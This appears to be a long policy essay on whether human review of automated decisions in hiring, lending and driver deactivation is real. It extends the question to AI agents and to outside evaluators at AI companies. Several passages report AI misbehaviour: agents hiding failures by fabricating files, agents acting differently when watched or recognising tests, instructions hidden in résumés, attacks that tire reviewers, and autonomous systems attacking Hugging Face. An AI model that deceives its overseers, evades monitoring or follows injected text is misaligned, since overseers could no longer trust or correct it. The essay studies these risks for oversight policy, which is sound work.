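The two courts heard much the same story about the Kraków team but expected different things of Uber. The drivers' unions objected that the 2021 ruling put too much of the burden of proof on workers, the news site Pitane Blue reported. On appeal, the drivers had to show that Uber had used software to evaluate them and that losing their accounts seriously affected them. Neither was difficult, since Uber did not effectively dispute the profiling and the drivers had lost their income. Uber then had to explain what its staff had contributed, and its general description of the procedure was not enough.

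The burden fell on the side that could have kept the evidence, as under Colorado's presumption. Under the GDPR, firms must also be able to show that they comply.

In two linked rulings, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain most of the other systems the drivers had asked about, such as those that matched drivers with passengers and estimated the probability of fraud. Both companies had argued that the information was a trade secret. According to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court considered a complete refusal disproportionate because of how automated dismissals and discipline affect workers.

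But the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that Austria's regulator has read the same provision more broadly. The limit also means drivers may need the explanation to prove they are entitled to it. Putting the burden of proof on the company solves this problem only for drivers who can get to court.

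Even then, a company can delay complying. Uber responded to the order mainly by describing its human review again. In October 2023 the District Court held that Uber owed two drivers €584,000 in penalties (€4,000 a day for 146 days), according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

### Which step is the decision

A court has to identify the decision before it can judge whether a person reviewed it. When one company produces a score and another acts on it, each can say that the other made the decision.

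When an applicant whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the lender did not know the formula and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

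The ruling means that a nominal reviewer at the bank no longer keeps the score outside Article 22, but somebody still has to establish how strongly the bank relies on it. Frequent agreement isn't proof of that. If the bank uses a cut-off, a regulator could instead compare applicants just above and just below it. In this invented example, two banks buy the same score and treat 600 as the pass mark:

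| Applicant's score | Refused by Bank A | Refused by Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 580–589 | 62% | 97% |
| 590–599 | 58% | 95% |
| 600–609 | 54% | 20% |
| 610–619 | 50% | 17% |

Applicants with 598 and 602 points are nearly alike, so officers who judge the files for themselves should refuse both at about the same rate. Bank A's refusal rate falls gradually as scores rise, but Bank B's drops by 75 percentage points at the pass mark, which suggests that its officers follow the score whatever else is in the file. This comparison requires several hundred applicants near the pass mark and someone with the power to demand the data. It works less well for recruiters who choose from a ranked list, although a regulator could compare how often they choose the last candidates on the first screen and the first ones on the next.

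American courts have faced the same question without a rule like Article 22. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked his record with CrimSAFE, a screening product from CoreLogic. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was later withdrawn.

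WinnResidential's review of the application was nominal at best. The report included an instruction to verify that the record applied to the applicant. But the company had set CrimSAFE to hide the details from on-site staff, because executives feared that leasing commissions would influence the staff's decisions. The leasing agent could not check the record and told Arroyo only that the application had failed. WinnResidential later said in a legal filing that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. It let Mikhail move in about 14 months after refusing him.

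Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that its product had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. The U.S. Department of Justice supported her side in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, but she lost that claim on appeal in the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The court accepted that the Fair Housing Act can apply to companies that are not landlords. But it held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because WinnResidential had chosen which records counted, how far back to search, who could see the results and what to do about a match.

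Arroyo also compared the case to one in which a manager fires an employee because of a biased supervisor's false complaints. In such a case, the manager's decision does not necessarily cancel the effect of the supervisor's bias. The Second Circuit replied that WinnResidential had applied its own policy and had not simply carried out CoreLogic's.

The court had a good reason for this distinction, since by choosing the settings WinnResidential had in effect decided that a pending charge would count. But the court did not have to decide whether anyone at WinnResidential had properly reviewed Mikhail's application, because the company had already settled with Arroyo and was not a defendant. The vendor could therefore rely on the landlord's power to look at the record, even though the agent who turned Arroyo away could not see it.

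CoreLogic's screening business, since renamed SafeRent Solutions, had less success defending a product that gave landlords less control. *A Home for Digital Equity* describes the lawsuit that two renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, brought in 2022 on behalf of Black and Hispanic tenants who used housing vouchers. They alleged that SafeRent's score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, which would pay much of the rent. SafeRent chose the factors and their weights. Louis's prospective landlord told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result, so by her account there was not even nominal review.

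A judge let the main claims against SafeRent proceed in 2023, and the parties settled the next year for about $2.3 million. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing, but it agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an independent organisation validated the score. The settlement left open whether a court would have found that SafeRent made the decisions.

*Mobley v. Workday* raises this question for hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him 80 to 100 times. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as the employers' "agent". Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

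On this theory, Workday benefits if its customers' recruiters really made the decisions, but it needs their records to prove it. A vendor in this position has a reason to insist that customers document their reviews. Mobley had much less evidence. He alleged that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no recruiter read the application, although one in another time zone could have.

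In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to continue, and in July Lin refused Workday an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeal would have challenged a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in June Lin also let a claim proceed that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations, and Lin has not decided whether the software discriminated or how much employers relied on it.

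### What time logs can show

Timestamps are far more useful to someone who can see all of them. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal records from Cigna, a US health insurer. Cigna's software checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on the company's list of acceptable ones for the diagnosis. If it was not, the software sent the claim to a doctor to sign the denial. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

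Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive tests, matches codes without using AI, and takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, and no court appears to have decided whether they are. Cigna could lose even if it is right about its software, because the dispute is partly about whether a doctor had to review each claim.

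Logs like these can prove that a review was too short to be real, since nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the file was read, because a recruiter can leave it open while answering emails. Averages can also mislead, because a recruiter who spends five seconds on each of 90 files and about 19 minutes on each of another ten still averages about two minutes per file. A regulator therefore needs the time spent on every file and some idea of how long a competent person takes to read one.

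Once employers know that regulators check these logs, some will slow their reviewers down without making them more careful. Their software could, for example, disable the "reject" button for two minutes. The delay would still remove some of the savings from nominal review, and recruiters who have to wait anyway would have less reason to skip reading the file.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

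A record of what else the reviewer consulted is better evidence of the quality of a review than the time spent on it. The most convincing record contains information the tool did not have, such as a driver's answers in an interview. A written explanation is weaker evidence, because software can generate a different paragraph for each of 300 rejections from the scores alone. Investigators could check whether the reviewer opened the documents the explanation cites, and whether the explanation was written before the employer rejected the applicant.

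Test cases measure whether reviewers notice errors, while the other records give only indirect evidence of this. An employer needs many planted errors to measure its reviewers' accuracy precisely, but a regulator can expose purely nominal review with far fewer. If competent reviewers would catch half of a certain type of error, the chance that they would miss all ten planted examples is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in 1,000. For harder errors, which they would catch only a fifth of the time, the chance is about one in nine, so the regulator would need 20 files or more before drawing a conclusion.

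A regulator could plant these files from outside by sending in fictitious applications, much as New York State's auditors posed as callers to test the city's complaint hotline. But it would have to guess which applications the tool gets wrong. An inspector with access to the software could find real errors first and then add similar files to the queue. Inspectors can also watch reviewers work and interview them in private, which may reveal a quota or a manager who discourages overrides. Bank examiners already have this kind of access to lenders' records and staff.

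These methods work best against the extreme cases. The hardest reviewer to detect opens each file, spends three minutes on it, writes a sensible note and then defers to the score. The hiring experiments suggest that many conscientious people review this way, and their employers may believe that the review is real. Time logs and written records would not expose this deference. Test cases or a jump in refusals at the cut-off might, but the current legal tests for human review include neither.

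Placing the burden of proof on employers requires the least work from regulators, because employers have to produce the evidence. It also penalizes some employers whose reviewers were careful but kept no notes. That seems acceptable for decisions about people's jobs and homes, provided that the law specifies beforehand what employers must record.

### Who goes looking

The Amsterdam drivers knew that Uber had closed their accounts, suspected that software was responsible, and had a union's support. Rejected job applicants rarely have these advantages, and New York City, which relied mainly on their complaints, received very few.

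The EEOC, the main US agency for job discrimination, has not filled this gap. It had not brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI even before the administration turned against disparate impact, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The software in its iTutor case applied a simple age cutoff. The agency did file a brief supporting Mobley. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so a group of applicants could not use it to bring a case like the drivers'.

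Public authorities can impose much larger penalties than a few drivers can win. On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber is appealing the fine.

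This fine is weaker evidence about nominal review than its size suggests. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, no human reviewed the deactivations, so the authority did not have to judge the quality of a review. The case still took six years. A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) notes, and the case passed from the French regulator to the Dutch one because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. An investigation into whether reviewers had paid enough attention would probably be harder.

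When regulators catch few violations, each penalty has to be larger to deter the rest. An employer that skips ten minutes of reading on each of 3,000 applications saves 500 hours, or $20,000 at $40 an hour. If regulators catch one such employer in 100, the fine has to exceed $2 million to make nominal review unprofitable. New York City's theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year is well below that, and California's new penalties will also depend on how many violations somebody finds. If regulators inspected enough employers to catch one in ten, a fine of just over $200,000 would be enough.

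In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Article 29 Working Party, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities will examine how employers that use automated screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access to information. Each authority decides whether to take part, so scrutiny of employers will vary by country.

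The authorities have not yet published a common method. It may be a questionnaire or an audit guide, according to *Automated Recruitment*, an article from the privacy-management platform Privacy Track. The article advises employers to measure how long reviewers take, whether they can see the underlying data and how often they depart from the tool's recommendation, although override rates mislead for the reasons already given. A questionnaire alone would mostly collect employers' descriptions of their own procedures, the sort of evidence that satisfied the Amsterdam District Court in 2021. Authorities that also ask for scores, timestamps and a sample of files could check those descriptions and find tools that hide low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default screen, so that nobody reviews or formally rejects those applications.

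## Whether human review carries over to AI agents

People who agree about how well human review works for hiring and lending software can still disagree about whether it would work for AI agents. This third disagreement is the hardest to settle with evidence, because regulators have decades of experience with scores but very little with agents, and most writing on overseeing agents consists of arguments, models and design advice. We can still check which assumptions behind the older laws hold for agents.

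Individual review works best when one identifiable decision affects one person. The output has to have no effect until a human acts on it, and the reviewer has to be able to judge it. Review after the decision also assumes that the employer can still undo the harm. A résumé score fits these assumptions fairly well, because it sits in one applicant's file until somebody uses it.

### An agent that fills 40 jobs

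Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to fill 40 nursing jobs. The agent writes the advertisements, chooses where to post them, screens applications, emails questions to applicants, books interviews and sends rejections. One recruiter supervises the agent, which takes about 2,000 actions a day.

On Monday the agent finds that one job board brings few replies and stops advertising there. Nurses who trained abroad happen to rely on that board, so some of them never hear about the jobs. Because those nurses never apply, the hospital has nobody to notify and nobody can ask for a review.

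On Tuesday the agent adds recent local experience to its screening criteria. On Wednesday it emails a question to 600 applicants and lowers the rank of those who do not answer within a day. On Thursday it proposes to reject 140 people, including a nurse with a foreign degree, and the recruiter approves. Her rejection is an identifiable decision, but the steps that counted against her came earlier, and no human reviewed them. The SCHUFA ruling might let her challenge Tuesday's change as a decision in itself, but it would help less if she lost the job through 30 small steps, none of them decisive.

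Baum and Laux point out that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The recruiter is a gate for rejections, because none goes out without her approval, so the hospital could truthfully claim that a person approved every rejection. But she is at most a switch for the screening criteria and has no role in the choice of job boards unless someone tells her about it.

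A hospital that uses an AI agent for recruiting decides whether the agent's output must wait for human review. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The agent can pause for approval before every potentially consequential action. It can act first and show a person the result before continuing. Or it can run by itself and stop only at a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence. Each arrangement leaves the recruiter with less to do than the one before, but also with less chance of preventing a mistake.

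Even when the agent waits, the recruiter may be unable to judge what it proposes. On Thursday she sees a list of 140 names and a summary, but not the four days of work behind them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. It also cites a study in which agents that could not complete a task sometimes hid the failure, for example by fabricating files. The recruiter could read the agent's log instead, but such logs are long, dense and spread across several components.

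The hospital can withdraw a rejection while the job is still open, but it cannot undo everything. If the agent mentions a nurse's health problem to her current employer while checking a reference, no later review will help her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a recalled email has still been read, so a company has to judge reversibility by an action's effects on people, not by whether the database can restore the old entry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop switches and rollbacks may fail for the same reason.

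### How much one person can review

At three minutes each, reviewing 2,000 actions takes 100 hours. The hospital would need 13 people working eight-hour days to check one day of the agent's work, which would cost $4,000 at $40 an hour. If the recruiter tried to do it alone in eight hours, she would have about 14 seconds for each action.

Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can also make her less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends five actions a day to a human with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and may let a dangerous one through, so the second safeguard may be less safe than it looks. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people. Mitchell and colleagues report the same "approval fatigue" among people who use agents, though part of their evidence is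 users' own accounts.

Careful review therefore has to be selective. At three minutes each, the recruiter can review 160 actions in eight hours, or 8 percent of the total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agent down, or adding reviewers, when requests exceed it. A law could require this. If employers had to show that reviewers had the time reasonably necessary for each case, as Colorado's rules on rebutting the presumption provide, the number of reviewers would limit how fast the agent could run.

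Someone also has to choose the 160 actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. That is sensible, but if the agent itself judges what is uncertain, it will not refer actions it is wrongly confident about. The document also reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. For instance, an applicant might hide instructions to the agent in a résumé.

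*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a simple formula for how much to delegate. If an agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

T = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β reflects how far mistakes spread into later actions. If a review takes three minutes and the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, *c* is $2. With the book's illustrative β of 1.5, the total cost is lowest when the agent takes 78 percent of its actions without review if *h* is $0.60, but only 8 percent if *h* is $1.60. Once *h* reaches $2, the total cost is lowest when the hospital reviews every action.

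The formula shows why the hospital should treat rescheduling an interview differently from rejecting a nurse. But it assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, so it ignores the mistakes reviewers make through fatigue or ordinary inattention. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured the harm from unreviewed actions or how far it spreads. A hospital that guesses *h* is $0.60 when it is $1.60 would delegate far too much.

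### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the main legal link between the older mandates and AI agents. It covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies the list to the hospital.

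| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the agent often misreads foreign qualifications, and sees when it changes its criteria |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she is likely to approve what it proposes |
| Interpret its output correctly | She can tell that some of the 140 rejections depend on an unanswered email |
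| Disregard, override or reverse its output | She can restore the old criteria and put applicants back on the list |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop it without leaving nurses booked for interviews that nobody will hold |

Baum and Laux contrast this with Article 22 of the GDPR, under whose wording the outcome depends on whether a human took part in the decision. Under Article 14, the test is whether a human was able to oversee the system effectively. A recruiter might not approve any rejections, but might watch the agent closely and stop it when it goes wrong. Baum and Laux think a well-designed arrangement of this kind can protect people better than a human approval step that exists only in name.

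That recruiter's hospital would still have to comply with the GDPR. If no human took part in the rejections, Article 22 would restrict them as solely automated decisions, however well she watched the agent. Together, the two laws give the hospital a reason to have someone review the rejections and someone oversee the whole process. If the same recruiter does both, she has to judge a process she is helping to run. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person at a higher level to look for patterns across decisions.

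Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, no maximum workload and no share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which suggests stricter measures for agents but leaves companies to work out what they are. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

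The Act does not define an agent either. An agent that recruits nurses is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but one that changes a company's software overnight may fall outside Article 14.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The proposed rewrite of Article 22 comes from the same package, but this law is already final. The Council of the EU adopted it on June 29, 2026, and it took effect on July 27, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus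 on Artificial Intelligence*. Employers could therefore use recruitment agents for another year before Article 14 covers them.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

An overseer who can override a system also has to know when to do so, which gets harder as the system improves. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies comparing people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and to worsen them where the AI was better.

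Even if the agent becomes more accurate than the reviewer, that may not justify removing her, because overall accuracy gives a misspelled email the same weight as a disclosure of someone's medical history. In the following invented example, the agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 100 wrong. Two of the mistakes are serious and cost $100,000 each, and the rest cost $50 each. The reviewer catches half of the mistakes in the actions she checks and wrongly reverses 4 percent of the correct actions, at $50 per reversal. In the last column, she checks only 500 high-stakes actions, which include both serious mistakes and no other mistakes.

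| Invented figures | No review | Review of all 10,000 actions | Review of 500 high-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes left | 100 | 446 | 119 |
| Serious mistakes left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the mistakes | $204,900 | $122,250 | $105,900 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $204,900 | $142,250 | $106,900 |

Full review more than quadruples the number of mistakes but still saves money, because it prevents one disaster. Selective review saves more, and would probably do better than the table shows, since a person who checks 500 actions is less tired than one who checks 10,000. But its saving depends on knowing beforehand where the serious mistakes will be. Selective review would miss a serious mistake in an action that looked routine, such as dropping a job board.

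A reviewer can sometimes catch an error without being better than the agent overall, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A recruiter who could not compare 3,000 nurses as consistently as the agent can still look up one nurse's licence in the official register. But she has no such way to check a prediction that a nurse will leave within a year. If the agent's predictions are usually better than hers, her disagreement is weak evidence that the agent is wrong.

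The recruiter's ability may also decline. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators of automated systems lose the practice they need to take over when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents likewise wears down the skills it requires. Their position paper draws largely on other kinds of AI and automation, so it does not establish how quickly this happens with agents. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that users are supposed to authorise.

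One remedy is to have recruiters regularly screen some applications without the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends reserving a share of decisions for people. The practice costs money and may produce slightly worse decisions on those applications, so an employer under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to drop it.

### Whether AI may help the reviewer

Colorado bars reviewers from using AI assistance when an applicant asks for a human review. This rule could still work if an agent made the original decision, because the reviewers' workload depends on how many people appeal rather than how many actions the agent took. If ten nurses appeal, a recruiter can read ten files unaided, even if each includes several pages of the agent's log.

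Supervising the agent all day is different, because nobody can read 2,000 entries without help. Companies already use AI for this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one advanced AI agent typically monitors another.

A monitoring model may make the same mistakes as the agent and so fail to catch them. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and the monitor would normally catch 90 percent of them, leaving ten. If 40 of the mistakes come from a weakness that the two systems share, such as a tendency to misread foreign degrees, the monitor might miss all 40 and catch 54 of the other 60, leaving 46. The recruiter would see the same wrong answer about the nurse's degree from both systems and feel more confident in it.

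Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight requires a judgment at least partly independent of the system. They worry that people can lose this independence gradually, as with a doctor who has used an intensive-care warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor can still override an alert, but partly with reasoning learned from the system. A young recruiter who has only seen the agent's rankings might likewise learn from them what makes a good nurse.

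Some kinds of help threaten independence less than others. Ordinary software can check that the agent sent exactly as many rejections as the recruiter approved, which requires no judgment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw record of its actions. A second model could find the log entries about one nurse for the recruiter to evaluate, much as highlighted passages helped the law students who checked debt cases. However, the model might overlook an important entry. The most independent evidence comes from outside both systems. For example, the nursing college can confirm the degree by phone even if every model misread it.

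The recruiter could also check a random sample of actions without AI help, to estimate how many mistakes the agent and the monitor both miss. Checking twenty actions a day would take her an hour. If 1 percent of actions are wrong, about four in five of these daily samples will contain no mistakes, so she would need months of samples for a useful estimate. Even then, she would probably learn little about mistakes that occur once in 10,000 actions.

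For agents, a rule that let AI find evidence but not recommend an outcome would make more sense than a complete ban. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a summary that lists a nurse's unanswered email first and her 12 years of experience last is close to a recommendation.

### The case for keeping parts of human review

Supporters of extending human review to AI agents can argue for keeping the parts that made review worthwhile, without requiring a person to approve every action. One part is the authority to stop the system, backed by protection from retaliation like that in the Platform Work Directive. This authority is more useful with an agent than with a scoring tool, because a recruiter who finds a change the day after it was made can protect every later applicant, not just the one whose file she is reading. She also needs practical ways to intervene, and *Risks and Controls for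 Multi-Agent Systems* mentions pausing the work, withdrawing the agent's access to tools and reversing actions that have not yet taken effect.

Records matter more too, since a person cannot remember or reconstruct 2,000 actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording the source of each instruction, so that an investigator can tell whether an unusual action began with the employer or with text in an attachment. In the book's invented example, a lending agent proposes about 300 actions a day to a human reviewer. The agent has no data on customers' sex but infers it from their names. In a simulated log with bias built in, it proposed adverse actions, such as freezing an account, about six percentage points more often for customers it inferred were women than for equally risky customers it inferred were men. Someone approving the proposals one at a time could not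 see this pattern, but an audit found it because the log included the agent's inferences.

A named person with more power than the recruiter should be responsible for the agent. In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that their legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). A senior manager can hire more reviewers or slow the agent down, so holding the manager responsible is fairer than blaming whoever clicked "approve". Naming someone does not prevent failures, however, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) rightly cautions that a named reviewer does not prove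 that oversight works.

People would then directly review only high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the hospital, these might be rejections, changes to the screening criteria and any message that discloses personal information to an outsider. This would cover much of what the older laws protect, and it would have caught Tuesday's change.

### The case against

Critics can reply that this leaves most of the agent's work without human review, and that the authority to stop the agent is less useful when it acts quickly. An agent can email 600 people before the recruiter has finished reading the first message. For fast actions, the hospital has to rely on limits it sets in advance, such as a rule that the agent may not contact anyone's current employer.

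*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates what such limits could achieve when one agent passes work to another. In its example, a task passes through eight handoffs, each with an 8 percent chance that the next agent asks for more power than it should have. With no checks, about 49 percent of tasks end in an action that nobody authorised. If software refuses 95 percent of the excessive requests at each handoff, the figure falls to about 3 percent, and a further check on the final action reduces it to 0.3 percent. The figures are illustrative and assume that the failures are independent, which would not be true if one attacker caused them all. The limits also do nothing about an agent that stays within its powers but misunderstands its goal, so they probably would not have stopped the recruitment agent from dropping a job board.

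A more fundamental objection is that an agent might behave differently when someone is watching. A scoring tool gives the same résumé the same score whether or not a recruiter will check it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans, explanations or timing that hide a problem. They also describe how developers could cause this unintentionally by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries that discourage questions.

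They present this as a risk and do not show that it is common. But the UK AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, the tests that expose a nominal human reviewer may work less well on the agent. A recruiter usually cannot tell a planted file from a real one, but an agent that recognises a test could pass it and then act differently on real applications. The hospital would be unlikely to discover this from its own logs, and it would normally lack the access to the underlying model needed to investigate further.

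## Whether audits and examiners carry over to AI developers

The hospital cannot look inside the model behind its recruitment agent, but the company that built the model can. An outside auditor or examiner working at that company could read its safety tests, question its engineers and compare what it publishes with what it knows. They would not have to approve 2,000 actions a day or choose nurses better than the agent does. The institutions around human review may therefore carry over to advanced AI better than individual reviewers do.

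Supporters of using audits and examiners to oversee AI developers point to bank supervision, which gave lenders a lasting reason to test their models. Sceptics answer that auditors need an agreed measure, and that none exists for the danger of an AI model.

### Three kinds of outside check

The table compares an audit under New York City's Local Law 144, a fair lending examination of a bank, and the evaluations that outside researchers began inside AI companies in late 2026.

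| | Hiring-tool audit | Bank examination | Evaluation inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the scope | The city's rules, though the employer judges whether they apply | The regulator | The company and the evaluator, by agreement |
| Who pays | Usually the employer or the tool's developer | The regulator, in some cases from fees that banks must pay | Often the evaluator's donors, while the company supplies computing and equipment |
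| Access | Data that the employer or developer hands over | Internal records and staff | From near-employee access to a short list of models and files |
| Standard applied | Impact ratios, with no minimum | Fair lending law, with no fixed ratio | The evaluator's judgment, or the company's own claims and thresholds |
| Power to order changes | None | Can direct corrections, with formal enforcement behind them | None |
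| Publication | The employer posts a summary | Confidential | The evaluator publishes, after the company's redactions |

An examiner's independence depends less on who pays it than on who can end the relationship. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank cannot pick its examiner or stop paying because it dislikes the findings. A bank can sometimes change regulators, with bad results. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a fee-funded agency with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. An AI evaluator that takes no fee is freer than a paid auditor, but it still needs the company's permission to come back.

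### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Autonomous systems at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised similar access.

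Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on October 15. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. It encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

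Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to a Ukrainian report that quotes the terms (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic does not pay METR, which is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies and refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*).

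OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a separate task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results |
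| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests pick up behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms for Transluce are much narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

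OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The public may need those results most, because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A bank's examination report is secret too, but a public authority holds it and can act on it.

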